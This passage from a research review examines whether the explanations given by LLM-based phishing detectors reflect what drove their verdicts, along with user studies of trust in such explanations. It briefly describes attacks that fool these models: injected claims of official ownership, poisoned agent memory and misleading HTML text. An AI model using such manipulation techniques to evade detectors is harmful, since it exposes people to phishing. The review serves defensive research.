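| Average confidence, out of 5 | 3.83 | 2.77 |
| Average helpfulness rating, out of 5 | 4.64 | 3.09 |

The gap on phishing sites was large and statistically significant (p < 0.01), while the gap on genuine sites narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055). The explained group did no worse on genuine sites, so its better score on phishing sites was not just the result of calling more sites phishing. This was a risk because warnings that only list bad signs could have made people suspicious of every site.

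The least skilled participants benefited most from explained warnings. On average, they judged 5.0 of the eight sites correctly with generic warnings and 6.8 with explained ones. The most skilled participants scored 7.3 and 7.5, so they had little room to improve. The effect of the warning depended on skill (analysis of variance, p < 0.005), although the low-skill groups contained only 16 and 13 people.

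Participants also had to justify each judgement. On the four unexplained phishing sites, the explained group named 7.84 correct cues on average, compared with 5.45 for the generic group. This suggests that people had learned the cues rather than simply guessing "phishing" more often.

The test was fairly easy, however, because the researchers picked phishing sites that shared cues with the earlier warnings, such as a suspicious address, hosting on somebody else's domain or an unrealistic offer. Participants also judged the sites within the same 25-minute session. The study therefore shows that people can recognise a cue shortly after reading about it, but not how they would do a month later or against a new kind of trick. The rise in confidence is also hard to interpret, because the paper does not report confidence separately for right and wrong judgements. Fewer than half of the participants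 in each group judged one genuine site correctly.

### The case for doing without faithful reasons

PhishXplain generates its reasons without information about why the detector flagged the page, yet its readers still learned something. This is good evidence that reasons can help users without being faithful.

It also makes sense in principle. On the fake Brindlepay page, the florist's address is a good reason not to type in a password, whether or not it influenced the detector. If the detector reacted to the shade of blue instead, a faithful explanation would be worse for the visitor, because it would give them a poor reason to leave and might teach them to distrust harmless blue pages.

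Herrewijnen and colleagues make a related argument about language models in general. They suggest treating a model's explanation of its own answer as an argument for a person to weigh, not as a report of how the model reached the answer. For example, a doctor could use a model to collect the evidence for and against several diagnoses and then make the decision. The value of that evidence doesn't depend on how the model produced it.

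Yet they also write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". Whether an explanation has to be faithful depends on the action. A visitor who leaves a page because the warning says it has the wrong address only needs that claim to be true, even if the detector flagged the page for another reason. A site owner who changes a page so that the detector will stop flagging it needs the explanation to identify what led the detector to flag it.

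The argument that explanations need not be faithful is therefore convincing for a visitor who receives a correct warning, but weaker when the verdict is wrong.

### When the verdict is wrong

Outside security, several experiments have found that explanations make people more likely to accept wrong answers as well as right ones. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional model, and explanations increased their reliance on both its correct and its incorrect answers. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people could revise their first choice after seeing an AI's suggestion. They switched to it in 48 per cent of cases when it was right and 34 per cent when it was wrong. Text explanations were especially misleading for people without experience of AI, who followed wrong suggestions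 73 per cent of the time.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested different kinds of explanation on problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Participants had finished high school but mostly could not solve the problems themselves. Each judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong. Those who saw only the answer accepted 60 per cent of the right answers and 54 per cent of the wrong ones. Those who also saw an explanation arguing for the answer accepted 74 and 58 per cent. With arguments for and against, participants accepted 68 and 47 per cent, the lowest acceptance of wrong answers in any group. With a summary of the model's reasoning trace, they accepted 66 and 51 per cent, a smaller improvement over the answer alone on both measures.

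Each group had only 25 people and made about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the differences of four and seven points in those judgements could easily be due to chance. The rise in acceptance of right answers is more substantial. Palod and colleagues describe one-sided explanations as persuasive but not informative, and their data are consistent with that description but do not establish it.

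In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025), 34 people judged e-mails alone and with a chatbot based on Llama 2 7B. The chatbot slightly raised the share of phishing e-mails they caught, from 91 to 94 per cent. After talking to it, people corrected a wrong judgement in 14 cases and abandoned a right one in only three. They ignored correct advice in eight cases, so too little trust was a more common problem than too much. But the odds that people followed the chatbot were nearly five times as high when it stated its verdict firmly, even though a firm verdict could be wrong.

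The most relevant experiment for missed attacks is Microsoft's *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), in which 167 professional security analysts sorted e-mails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group worked without AI. Another saw the verdicts of Microsoft's phishing agent and could open a file with its justification for each. The agent had made no mistakes on these e-mails, so Bono created some by labelling malicious e-mails as harmless and giving them justifications that fitted their content. For instance, a fake Microsoft 365 message received the justification the agent had written for a real one.

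Analysts who worked without AI wrongly passed 17 per cent of these malicious e-mails, while those who saw the agent's verdict passed 46 per cent (p = 0.001). The agent made much less difference with false alarms, of which analysts wrongly confirmed 48 per cent without its help and 54 per cent with it (p = 0.568).

The justifications for the missed attacks were unfaithful, because they came from other e-mails, but they may not have caused the errors. Analysts saw the label "not malicious" on the main screen, whereas the justification was in a separate file that some may never have opened. Bono had also told them that the agent was right about 95 per cent of the time when it called an e-mail harmless and 80 per cent when it called one malicious. These figures alone could explain why they trusted the harmless verdicts more. The experiment shows that a reassuring verdict with a plausible justification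 can mislead professionals, but it does not show how much the justification contributed.

Bono recommends that the agent close the e-mails it considers harmless without human review, since analysts tend to agree with it anyway. This would save a lot of time because most reported e-mails are harmless. However, analysts who saw the agent's wrong verdict still caught 54 per cent of the attacks it would have let through, although this was a smaller share than analysts without AI caught.

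None of these experiments compared faithful with unfaithful reasons, so whether faithful ones would have helped is a matter of argument. Suppose an agent judges a fake Microsoft 365 message to be safe because its layout matches the real ones. If the agent reports this, an analyst can see that the verdict rests on something any attacker can copy, whereas some other reassuring reason would hide that weakness.

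When a warning looks like a false alarm because its explanation contains an error, what the reader can conclude depends on whether the explanation is faithful. For example, a warning might say that an e-mail's Facebook link is an imitation, but the reader checks the address and sees that it really is facebook.com. If the detector flagged the e-mail because it mistook the link for an imitation, the verdict has lost its basis and the reader can reasonably ignore it. If the detector flagged it for another reason, such as a suspicious sender, the reader has refuted only the explanation, and the e-mail might still be dangerous. A reader who can't tell why the detector flagged the e-mail doesn't know whether to trust the warning.

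Faithful reasons are one remedy for wrong verdicts, but probably not the easiest. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* found that people relied less on wrong answers when they saw links to sources or noticeable inconsistencies in the explanation. Palod and colleagues had some success with presenting arguments on both sides. A warning about the Facebook message could similarly add that the link leads to a domain Facebook owns. That would help readers catch the mistake without telling them anything about how the detector works.

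### When somebody disputes the verdict

A person who disputes a verdict needs to know what produced it. Counterfactual explanations, which are common in cases like loan applications, tell a rejected applicant what change would have led to approval, such as a higher income. They are useful only if the lender's system would approve the changed application. Similarly, an explanation helps a company whose e-mails keep triggering warnings only if the change it suggests would stop them.

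APOLLO's tests show how such a company could be misled. The tool can look up an e-mail's first link on VirusTotal, a service that collects verdicts from dozens of security scanners, and add the results to its prompt. Without this information, GPT-4o classified 97 per cent of 4,000 e-mails correctly. Desolda and colleagues then gave it false scan results, in which six scanners had flagged the link in each genuine e-mail and 22 had cleared the link in each phishing one. Accuracy fell to 45 per cent. Judging by the published precision and recall, the model flagged practically all of the 2,000 genuine e-mails, while it still caught about 90 per cent of the phishing ones.

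For those genuine e-mails, the scan results clearly drove the verdict. The researchers didn't generate warnings in this test, so we don't know what reasons APOLLO would have given. But in the user study, they had it explain four features, none of which was a scan result: a numerical address, a misplaced ".com", a mismatch between a link's label and its destination, and a newly created domain. If six scanners wrongly listed a company's domain, the company might therefore receive a complaint about its link labels. Rewriting the labels would probably not help, because the company would need to get the scanners' lists corrected.

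The people affected may not realise they have this problem. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each explanation had helped them understand how an AI model, DeepSeek R1, reached its answer. One group saw the reasoning trace that R1 had written while working out the answer, and called it helpful in 56.5 per cent of cases. Another group saw arguments for the answer that a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written afterwards. They called these helpful in 83 per cent of cases, although V3 had played no part in producing the answers.

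## Detectors that name a brand and compare it with the web address

Some phishing detectors classify a page as phishing if the brand it presents doesn't match its domain. When such a detector gives the mismatch as its reason, the reason is faithful more or less by construction. But the detector must first identify the brand. Newer detectors also give reasons for that identification, such as the logo, title or colours, and their design doesn't ensure that those reasons are faithful.

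### Matching logos against a list

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Phishpedia*, applied the rule without a language model. Their detector stores the logos and genuine domains of often-imitated brands. One neural network finds the logo on a screenshot of the page, and another measures how similar it is to each stored logo. Let $s$ be the highest similarity, $b$ the brand that owns the best-matching logo, $D(b)$ that brand's genuine domains and $d$ the page's own domain. Phishpedia reports phishing when

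$$s > \theta \quad \text{and} \quad d \notin D(b)$$

where $\theta$ is a fixed threshold. Its explanation is the screenshot, marked with the logo, the imitated brand and any input boxes.

*Phishpedia*'s project page calls this a "causal visual annotation". The term fits the logo and the brand, since an attacker who altered the logo until it no longer matched would escape the alarm, but it does not fit the input boxes. *Inferring Phishing Intention via Webpage Appearance and Dynamics* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2022) points out that Phishpedia displays the boxes but does not use them to detect phishing. A reader who sees a password box outlined in a phishing alert would naturally assume that it contributed to the verdict.

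PhishIntention, the detector that Liu and colleagues built, does use the login form in its verdict. After finding a logo match and a wrong domain, it checks whether the page asks for credentials. If the page doesn't, PhishIntention clicks the buttons most likely to lead to one that does and examines the pages that open. It explains the credential check with a heatmap over the screenshot. To make the heatmap, it alters parts of the input and measures how much the output changes, so this part of the explanation comes from an experiment on the detector. The extra check also improved accuracy. In two months on live websites, PhishIntention raised 139 false alarms, compared with Phishpedia's 1,033, and found 1,942 phishing pages, compared with Phishpedia's 2,071.

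One of Phishpedia's false alarms came from matching the logo of a site called NSK to Visa's. Its explanation, that the page imitated Visa, was untrue, but it accurately reflected the detector's mistake, so the maintainers could see what to fix.

Both detectors miss imitations of any brand that isn't on their lists, and somebody has to keep the listed logos and domains up to date.

### The two-phase system of 2024

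In *Multimodal Large Language Models for Phishing Webpage Detection and Identification* (2024), Lee, Lim and colleagues replaced both the list and the logo matcher with general-purpose language models. A brand model identifies the company the page claims to represent, and an address model then checks whether the web address matches that company.

The brand model receives a screenshot, extracts from the HTML, or both. The extracts include the page title, the description meant for search engines, the file name of the small icon on the browser tab (the favicon), and the text of headers and footers. The prompt tells the model not to inspect the web address. When a screenshot is included, the model has to fill in seven fields, in this order:

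1. the brand
2. whether the page asks for credentials
3. whether it has a "call to action", such as a login button
4. a list of the credentials requested
5. a list of the calls to action
6. its confidence in the brand, from 0 to 10
7. supporting evidence, in at most 300 words

The address model receives the brand and the full web address. It answers "genuine" or "phishing", then gives its evidence, then gives the address it identifies as the brand's real one. It has no list of real addresses, so it relies on what it learned in training.

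Lee and colleagues collected their test pages in late 2023. The 2,981 benign pages came from a ranking of popular websites. The 1,499 phishing pages, which imitated 294 brands, came from a feed of about 377,000 reported addresses. A page counted as phishing only if four security services had all flagged it and human analysts agreed. This rule makes the labels reliable, but it probably excluded many of the pages that are hardest to recognise.

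With both kinds of input, GPT-4 reached an F1 score of about 0.92, Claude 3 Opus 0.90 and Gemini Pro 1.0 0.81. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of phishing pages caught. When the researchers replaced the address model with a plain text comparison between brand name and domain, Claude's recall on screenshots was about 65 per cent, against 92 per cent for the full system. The paper gives this difference as 17 points, but it is about 27. Adding hand-written rules, for example that Outlook belongs to Microsoft, did not make up the difference.

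These are old models, and the system did worse in later tests by other researchers. Chen, Kafai and colleagues (2026), in *MemoPhishAgent*, measured F1 scores of 0.83 and 0.74 for it on two public collections of pages.

### What the models cited as evidence

The paper's main example of an explanation is about a fake WhatsApp page. GPT-4 named WhatsApp as the brand with a confidence of 9.5. It cited the logo, a "characteristic green color scheme", the title, the page description and the header text as evidence. The address model then classified the page as phishing because its domain was polert.xyz instead of whatsapp.com.

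This example shows only that the model mentioned the brand's colour, although Lee and colleagues conclude from it that the model considers colour as well as the logo and the text. The evidence field comes last, so nothing in it could have influenced the choice of brand. A model that has just written "WhatsApp" and has 300 words to support it will probably list whatever on the page fits WhatsApp. The page's title was simply "WhatsApp", so the green may have had no effect on the model's choice.

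The abstract describes the system's evidence as "interpretable", which the paper supports with a handful of printed examples. Lee and colleagues did not count how often the models cited logos, titles or colours, check whether the cited features were on the page, or test whether they affected the verdicts. *Multimodal LLMs for Phishing Detection*, a 2025 summary by the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, makes the stronger claim that users can query the models for "insights into their reasoning process" and so understand the basis for a classification. No experiment in the paper supports that claim. *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?* later examined the use of different inputs on a much larger scale, with 19,131 phishing pages.

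Lee and colleagues ran an input ablation that could have partly tested the models' explanations. They gave each model the screenshot alone, the HTML extracts alone, and then both, and recorded when it named the right brand. For nearly 14 per cent of the samples, Gemini was right whenever it had the screenshot and wrong when it had only the HTML. If Gemini cited mainly the HTML title as evidence for one of these pages, there would be good reason to doubt that explanation. For nearly 5 per cent, Gemini was right with either input alone but wrong with both. A list of supporting features can't express this interference, because each input on its own led Gemini to the right brand.

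The researchers did not compare these results with the evidence the models had written. Such a comparison would not have separated the effect of the logo from that of the colours, because withholding the screenshot removes both.

They also tested 150 logos containing noise designed to fool older logo matchers. GPT-4 named the right brand for 146, Claude for 147 and Gemini for 138. Lee and colleagues suggest that the models did well because they have seen far more data than the older matchers and can draw on several features of a page at once. Only the second explanation would support the long lists of evidence, and the scores don't distinguish between the two.

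### The reason for the verdict and the reason for the brand

The system produces two sets of reasons. The address model explains the verdict, and the brand model explains the brand. Let $x$ be the page's content, $u$ its web address, $b$ the brand, $e$ the evidence for the brand and $v$ the verdict. The steps are then

$$b \sim p(b \mid x), \qquad e \sim p(e \mid x, b), \qquad v \sim p(v \mid b, u)$$

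The verdict depends on $b$ and $u$. The evidence $e$ plays no part in choosing either the brand or the verdict, so deleting it or replacing it with a list of different features would change neither.

It is unclear whether the address model receives the brand model's evidence. Lee and colleagues write that it receives the evidence along with the brand, but the input they print contains only the address and the brand. If the evidence is included, it could influence the verdict, but it could not have influenced the choice of brand, which it is meant to explain.

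An attack in Chen and colleagues' paper comes close to testing the link between brand and verdict. Some phishing pages sit on platforms where anyone can publish, such as Google's sites.google.com. The researchers edited screenshots of such pages to include a sentence declaring the page to be the official website of the platform's owner. If this leads the brand model to answer "Google" for a page on sites.google.com, the address model matches the brand to the address and passes the page. On a sample of 500 web addresses, the attack cut the two-phase system's recall from 80 to 52 per cent. Chen and colleagues don't report how often the named brand changed, but the drop in recall is hard to explain unless it changed often.

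The address model's reason is less certain to reflect what drove its verdict than Phishpedia's. Phishpedia compares two domains by a fixed rule, whereas the address model can use the brand and the address in any way. The full address of the fake WhatsApp page ended in "52Lp/whatsapp.html", and that or the domain ending ".xyz" might have been enough for the verdict without any comparison. The model also gives its verdict before its evidence, so it may have identified the mismatch only afterwards. Changing the brand while keeping the address the same would test whether the comparison mattered. Wording inside the address can matter too, and *ClaimMirage* (2026) studies how claims written into domain names change models' judgements.

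The comparison can also be faithful but wrong. *Can LLMs Reason About Brand Ownership?* (2026) tested four models on domains linked to 36 brands. Working from memory, the models wrongly classified 74 to 92 per cent of the brands' own domains as "not owned". A company may register many addresses for new products, or to stop attackers from registering them, and a model may never have seen them. Lee and colleagues' benign pages came from popular websites, whose addresses a model is more likely to know. The 2026 study recommends looking up a domain's registration record before classifying it.

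### When "the logo" means words

PhishLLM, which Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Less Defined Knowledge and More True Alarms*, introduced in the same year, also works without a list of brands. Its language model, GPT-3.5, receives only text, so other programs have to turn the page into words first:

1. A detector finds the logo on the screenshot.
2. One program writes a caption for the logo, and another reads any text in it.
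3. GPT-3.5 receives the caption and the text and answers with the brand's domain.
4. PhishLLM checks that this domain is live, searches Google Images for its logo, and compares the pictures it finds with the logo on the page.
5. GPT-3.5 reads the text of the whole page and decides whether the page asks for credentials. If it doesn't, PhishLLM clicks likely login buttons and looks again.
6. PhishLLM reports phishing if the page asks for credentials and its domain differs from the brand's, unless Google's search results include the page's domain.

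For T-Mobile's logo, for example, GPT-3.5 receives the caption "a white letter t on a pink background" and the text "T", and outputs "t-mobile.com". The model has a description of the logo's colour and shape but has not processed the picture.

Liu and colleagues measured how much each description contributes. On 3,640 popular websites, PhishLLM recognised 38 per cent of the brands from captions alone, 52 per cent from the text alone and 65 per cent from both. The text was more useful than the captions, and some of the captions' success may also have come from words, because a caption can contain the brand's name. The example caption in the model's prompt is "the logo for icy vein news and guides".

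So if an alert from PhishLLM attributes the brand to the logo, the model may have read the company's name. Some of the words may come from outside the logo, since Liu and colleagues mention that the description covers the text around it. PhishLLM struggles with wordless emblems, though a maintainer who took "the logo" to mean the picture would expect it to recognise them. It failed on one logo for which the model received only "a blue and white logo with a crown on it" and the words "Particular Empresa".

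The picture matters later, when PhishLLM compares it with search results from Google Images. If none matches, PhishLLM discards the brand and raises no alarm. Without this check, the system recognised 74 per cent of brands instead of 65, but its precision fell from 100 to 78 per cent. A faithful account would be that the words suggested the brand and the picture confirmed it.

Liu and colleagues write that a language model "inherently provides explanations for its predictions". But when the model names the brand, they limit its answer to ten tokens (words or parts of words), which is enough for a domain name but not for a reason. GPT-3.5 does give reasons in the credential check, where it lists words such as "password" and "sign in" before answering. The list seems to have some effect, since recall in this step fell from 92 to 82 per cent when the researchers had the model answer without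 it. This is better evidence than Lee and colleagues offer for their evidence field, but it is an average and doesn't show that the listed words decided any particular case.

### The Brindlepay page in both systems

The fake Brindlepay login on the florist's website shows where the two designs differ. Suppose that both systems' models can recognise Brindlepay and that Google Images has its logo.

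| Step | Two-phase system | PhishLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Material for naming the brand | Screenshot, title and other page text | Caption of the logo, and the word "Brindlepay" read from it |
| Answer | "Brindlepay", later supported by the logo, title and blue | "brindlepay.com", with no reason |
| Check on the answer | None | Logo matches pictures from Google Images |
| Login form | Brand model lists the e-mail and password fields | GPT-3.5 finds that the page asks for credentials |
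| Address | Address model judges that the florist's address doesn't fit Brindlepay | Florist's domain differs from brindlepay.com |
| Last check | None | Google search for the florist's domain |
| Likely verdict | Phishing | Benign, if the florist's domain appears in the results |

PhishLLM would probably miss the attack even after identifying the brand and detecting the mismatch. Liu and colleagues added the last check because companies often own several domains. Citigroup, for instance, uses both citi.com and citibank.com, and a detector that had only one of them on record would raise a false alarm on the other. In their test on 300 such domains, PhishLLM would have wrongly flagged 86 per cent without the check, which cleared them all. But an established florist's website is also likely to appear in Google's results, and the researchers acknowledge that attackers who break into legitimate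 websites can get past the check. A faithful reason for the benign verdict would cite Google's listing of the florist's domain and leave out the logo, title and blue colour.

The two-phase system gets the verdict right, and its reason, that the florist's address isn't Brindlepay's, refers to both inputs its address model received. The brand model's list of logo, title and blue is less certain to reflect how it identified Brindlepay, because it could have written the same list whether it took the name from the title, read it in the logo or recognised the shade of blue.

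The system's maintainers need to know how the model recognised the brand, because an attacker can defeat the system by hiding the brand from the model while leaving it visible to people. If the model recognised Brindlepay only from the title, the attacker just has to change the title, but that won't work if the model can also recognise the brand from the logo or the blue.

### From fixed steps to agents

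Later systems mostly changed where the evidence comes from and when the model writes it down. *KnowPhish*, by Li, Huang and colleagues, kept the list of brands but used a language model to help build it. *PhishAgent* (2024) gave a multimodal model brand information from online and offline sources, so it no longer had to rely on memory. *Adaptive Linguistic Prompting (ALP) Enhances Phishing Webpage Detection* (2025) reversed the order of the 2024 prompt and had the model write its reasoning and evidence before the verdict, so the evidence could at least influence it.

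MemoPhishAgent, a 2026 system from Chen and colleagues at Purdue University and Amazon, replaces the fixed sequence of steps with an agent, a language model that chooses each step based on what it has found so far. Its five tools fetch the page's text, examine a screenshot, examine a single image, search the web, and select links to check further. When the agent has enough evidence, it returns "malicious" or "benign" with a one-sentence reason. Amazon uses the system to check about 60,000 high-risk addresses a week.

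The agent also keeps a memory of its past investigations. Each entry contains the verdict, the sequence of tools the agent called, and a few keywords describing the page, such as "apple login". The tool sequence is a log of what the program did, so unlike a stated reason, it does not depend on the model's own description. If the log includes a web search, the search took place, but the log does not show whether the result affected the verdict.

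Chen and colleagues tested how much each tool mattered by removing it. On web addresses collected from social media, accuracy fell from 97 to 77 per cent without the screenshot tool, and recall fell from 91 to 73 per cent without the page-text tool. Both tools matter on average, but to find out whether one affected the verdict on a single page, one would have to run the agent on that page again without it.

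Here too, "the logo" can refer to text describing the logo. The single-image tool judges a picture from a written description of it, according to the simplified version of the prompt that Chen and colleagues print.

The agent's memory complicates the explanation further. When the agent meets a new page, it extracts keywords and searches its memory for earlier pages with similar keywords. If it finds none, it investigates from scratch. If it finds a few, it uses them as examples. If it finds enough close matches, it skips the investigation and takes a majority vote of their verdicts.

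Suppose the agent has already seen several fake Brindlepay logins. The page on the florist's website produces similar keywords, so the agent takes a vote of the earlier verdicts. Most were "malicious", so the new verdict is too. The florist's address may have played no part, because the agent draws its keywords from the page's text and appearance. Brindlepay's genuine login page might produce the same keywords and get the same verdict. Chen and colleagues report nearly perfect results for verdicts reached by vote, so such mistakes must have been rare in their data. They don't explain where the one-sentence reason comes from when a verdict is reached this way. A reason that mentioned the florist's address would be true but unfaithful, because the verdict came from the vote.

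Another experiment by Chen and colleagues shows that old verdicts influence new ones. They filled the memory with 100 verified investigations, reversed some of the verdicts, and ran the agent on 500 other addresses. Recall was 91 per cent with a correct memory, 84 per cent with a quarter of the verdicts reversed, and 75 per cent with half reversed. Under their voting rule, memory can force a misclassification whenever most of the matching verdicts are wrong, although they take the gradual decline as confirmation that it "cannot directly force misclassification". To explain such an error, the agent would have to name the earlier pages whose verdicts it counted, since the new page may contain nothing that accounts for it.

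## What seven models used and cited on 19,131 phishing pages

Lee and colleagues compared screenshots with HTML, but a screenshot combines the logo, the colours and much of the text. In *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?* (2025), Ji and Kim also gave models the logo alone and the web address alone, then counted the kinds of words the models used to explain their answers. Their study therefore provides both evidence of what the models could use and a record of what they cited for the same 19,131 phishing pages.

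### Naming the brand from part of a page

Ji and Kim tested two commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and five much smaller open ones: Qwen2.5-VL, Llama 3.2 Vision, Janus-Pro, DeepSeek-VL2 and a small, text-only version of DeepSeek R1. In the main test, a model received one or more parts of a phishing page and had to name the brand the page imitated. Under the published logo prompt, the model must give the brand, or "Unknown", followed by up to 100 words of evidence. As in Lee and colleagues' system, the evidence comes too late to influence the choice of brand.

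The table shows the percentage of brands each model named correctly. Most figures are averages over several settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. The figures for GPT-4.1, and all those in the last column, come from runs at the lowest temperature only.

| Model | Screenshot | Logo | HTML | Address | Screenshot and address | Screenshot, address and HTML |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
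| Gemini | 94.4 | 83.7 | 71.7 | 29.5 | 94.5 | 93.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.0 | 82.7 | 68.1 | 28.8 | 93.8 | 91.8 |
| Qwen | 91.0 | 80.1 | 64.8 | 14.1 | 86.5 | 85.0 |
| Llama | 87.7 | 79.1 | 59.7 | 25.0 | 59.7 | 74.2 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 84.1 | 75.9 | 51.3 | 19.2 | 80.1 | 76.8 |
| Janus | 77.9 | 78.5 | 59.0 | 23.2 | 72.8 | 49.3 |

R1 named 58 per cent of the brands from the HTML and about 16 per cent from the address. Every model did badly with the address alone, which is unsurprising, since a page that imitates Brindlepay may have a florist's address that doesn't identify the brand.

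A model that can name the brand may still give the wrong verdict. In a separate test, Ji and Kim asked the models to label the phishing pages, and 243 benign ones, as phishing, benign or uncertain. Janus could name 78 per cent of the brands from screenshots, but it labelled only 13 per cent of the phishing pages as phishing and was uncertain about 73 per cent. Qwen named 91 per cent of the brands and detected 65 per cent of the phishing pages. The baselines, Phishpedia and PhishIntention, detected 43 and 32 per cent with extended brand lists. The table is therefore evidence about how models recognise brands, and only indirectly about what drives their phishing verdicts.

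### Sufficient and necessary logos

An input ablation can show that a cue is sufficient or that it is necessary, and these require different experiments. Let $f(S)$ be the brand a model names when it receives the inputs $S$, and let $b$ be the right brand. For a given page, the logo is sufficient if

$$f(\text{logo alone}) = b$$

and necessary if the model gets the brand right from the whole screenshot but

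$$f(\text{screenshot with the logo removed}) \neq b$$

Ji and Kim tested sufficiency. Gemini named the brand from the logo alone on 84 per cent of the phishing pages, so a logo is often enough. That figure may be an underestimate, because only 88.9 per cent of the pages had a logo. If every page without one counted as a failure, Gemini named the brand on about 94 per cent of the pages with a logo, as good as its result with the whole screenshot.

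The experiments did not remove logos from otherwise intact screenshots, so they did not test whether the logo was necessary. The HTML results suggest that on many pages it wasn't, at least for a model that also had the source text. Gemini succeeded on 84 per cent of pages with the logo alone and 72 per cent with the HTML alone, so either input was enough by itself on at least 55 per cent of pages. When Gemini has both, it might use the logo, the title or a combination, and it would name the same brand each time.

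If Gemini receives a whole page and cites the logo, the ablation shows that the logo could have driven its verdict, but not that it did.

Testing whether a cue was necessary for a verdict requires something like the method in *Peek-a-Boo Reasoning* (2025), which masks one region of an image and checks whether the model's answer and reasoning change. *TraceScope* (2026) reports that logo-based detectors caught between 0 and about 12 per cent of phishing pages without logos, while its own system, which also examines a page's forms and scripts, caught 56 per cent. Such pages are a poor substitute for masking because they use generic templates, such as a bare "security update" form, and so differ from branded pages in more than the missing logo.

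Even where the logo was sufficient, the ablation doesn't show what about the logo mattered. A cropped logo still has a shape, colours and often the company's name. An explanation that cites the name doesn't reliably show that the name mattered, because models sometimes report words that aren't there. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Map Logos to Text via Semantic Entanglement*, tested models on logos with no text in them, such as McDonald's golden arches, and the models often claimed to read the brand name. OpenAI's o3 avoided this mistake on only 47 per cent of the wordless logos and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 46 per cent. Telling the models to extract only text they could see did not solve the problem. In such cases the model recognises the brand from the symbol and then reports its name as visible text, so an explanation that it identified the brand by reading the name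 would be wrong.

Li and colleagues also altered logos that did contain text. Inverting the colours left the three strongest models' reading scores at 97 to 99 per cent, while covering parts of the logo cut them to between 57 and 59 per cent. This suggests that colour matters little when a logo spells out the company's name. The result is weaker evidence about wordless emblems, where the model has no name to read.

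### When an extra input makes a model worse

Adding the address to the screenshot made almost no difference to Gemini or GPT-4.1, but it cut Llama's score from 88 to 60 per cent. At the lowest temperature, Llama failed on 2,055 pages with the screenshot alone and 6,990 with the address added. About half of its failures with both inputs were refusals to help, which would leave roughly 3,500 other errors, still many more than with the screenshot alone.

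The address sometimes led Llama to name the wrong brand and sometimes led it to name none. Accuracy counts both as failures, so the drop from 88 to 60 might suggest that addresses made Llama misidentify brands far more often than they did.

The effect of the address also depends on the other inputs, so no single figure can express how much a model relies on it. Gemini and GPT-4.1 gained nearly four percentage points from the address when they otherwise had only the logo, but nothing when they had the whole screenshot.

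In Ji and Kim's tests, the extra inputs came from the page itself and often added nothing useful. In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked models to name the brand on screenshots from a phishing data set, then added HTML text that pointed to a different brand. GPT-4o scored 89 per cent without the misleading text and 90 per cent with it, and Claude Sonnet stayed at 90. The open model Molmo fell from 87 to 41 per cent. When the picture and the text led Molmo to different answers and it gave one of the two, it gave the text's answer 60 per cent of the time. GPT-4o did so less than 1 per cent of the time.

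Because the screenshots stayed the same, the added text must have caused Molmo's extra errors. This is stronger evidence of reliance on text than any explanation Molmo might have written, but the result applies only to screenshots and text of roughly the same quality. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) points out that tests with fixed evidence can't show how a model's preference depends on how certain each source is. A model that ignores misleading HTML when the screenshot is sharp might follow it when the screenshot is blurred. *Which Source Wins?* (2026) describes a way to check this by making the image or the text harder to read in four steps and seeing whether the model's preference changes on the same item.

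### Counting the words in the explanations

Ji and Kim sorted the words in the models' answers into six groups: authentication and identity, layout and position, colour and style, interactive elements, text and language, and media and graphics. An answer counts towards a group if it contains any of that group's words, so one answer can count towards all six. They then looked at the answers where the model failed to name the right brand.

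When given screenshots, most models used words about text in their failed answers more often than words from any other group. For GPT-4.1, 89 per cent of failed answers contained them. Ji and Kim take this as a sign of "strong reliance on textual cues". When models were given logos, words about colour and style were usually the most common, appearing in 85 per cent of GPT-4.1's failed answers. With HTML, words about text appeared in 94 per cent of GPT-4.1's failed answers. Ji and Kim interpret this as evidence that text in the HTML often misleads models.

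To tell whether a group of words is associated with wrong answers, we need to compare $P(W \mid \text{wrong})$ with $P(W \mid \text{right})$, where $W$ means that an answer contains a word from the group. The study's appendix gives the rates for all answers rather than for right answers alone, which is nearly as good. The table shows the four models for which the study reports both relevant rates.

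| Model | Colour words with logos: all answers | Colour words with logos: failed answers | Text words with screenshots: all answers | Text words with screenshots: failed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 87% | 67% | 78% | 71% |
| Qwen | 94% | 79% | 73% | 85% |
| Janus | 94% | 78% | 78% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 80% | 66% | 45% | 33% |

With logos, all four models, as well as GPT-4.1 and Llama, used colour and style words less often when they failed. The high rate among failures therefore doesn't show that colour misled them. With screenshots, Qwen and Janus mentioned text more often when they failed, while Gemini and DeepSeek-VL2 mentioned it less often. With HTML, GPT-4.1 used words about text in 94.4 per cent of its failed answers and 94.6 per cent of all its answers. These nearly equal rates are no evidence that text in the HTML misled it, though it may well have.

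GPT-4.1's logo answers show how uninformative the raw figure is. Of its 3,306 failed answers, 442 contained no word from any group. Of the remaining failures, 97.7 per cent contained a colour or style word. The same was true of 98.5 per cent of its correct answers, a figure calculated from the appendix. GPT-4.1 seems to mention colour or style almost every time it describes a logo.

The counts also depend heavily on how a model writes. Given both the screenshot and the address, GPT-4.1 and Gemini were almost equally accurate, yet colour and style words appeared in 77 per cent of GPT-4.1's answers and 11 per cent of Gemini's. The models may use very different cues, but more likely GPT-4.1 describes more of the page.

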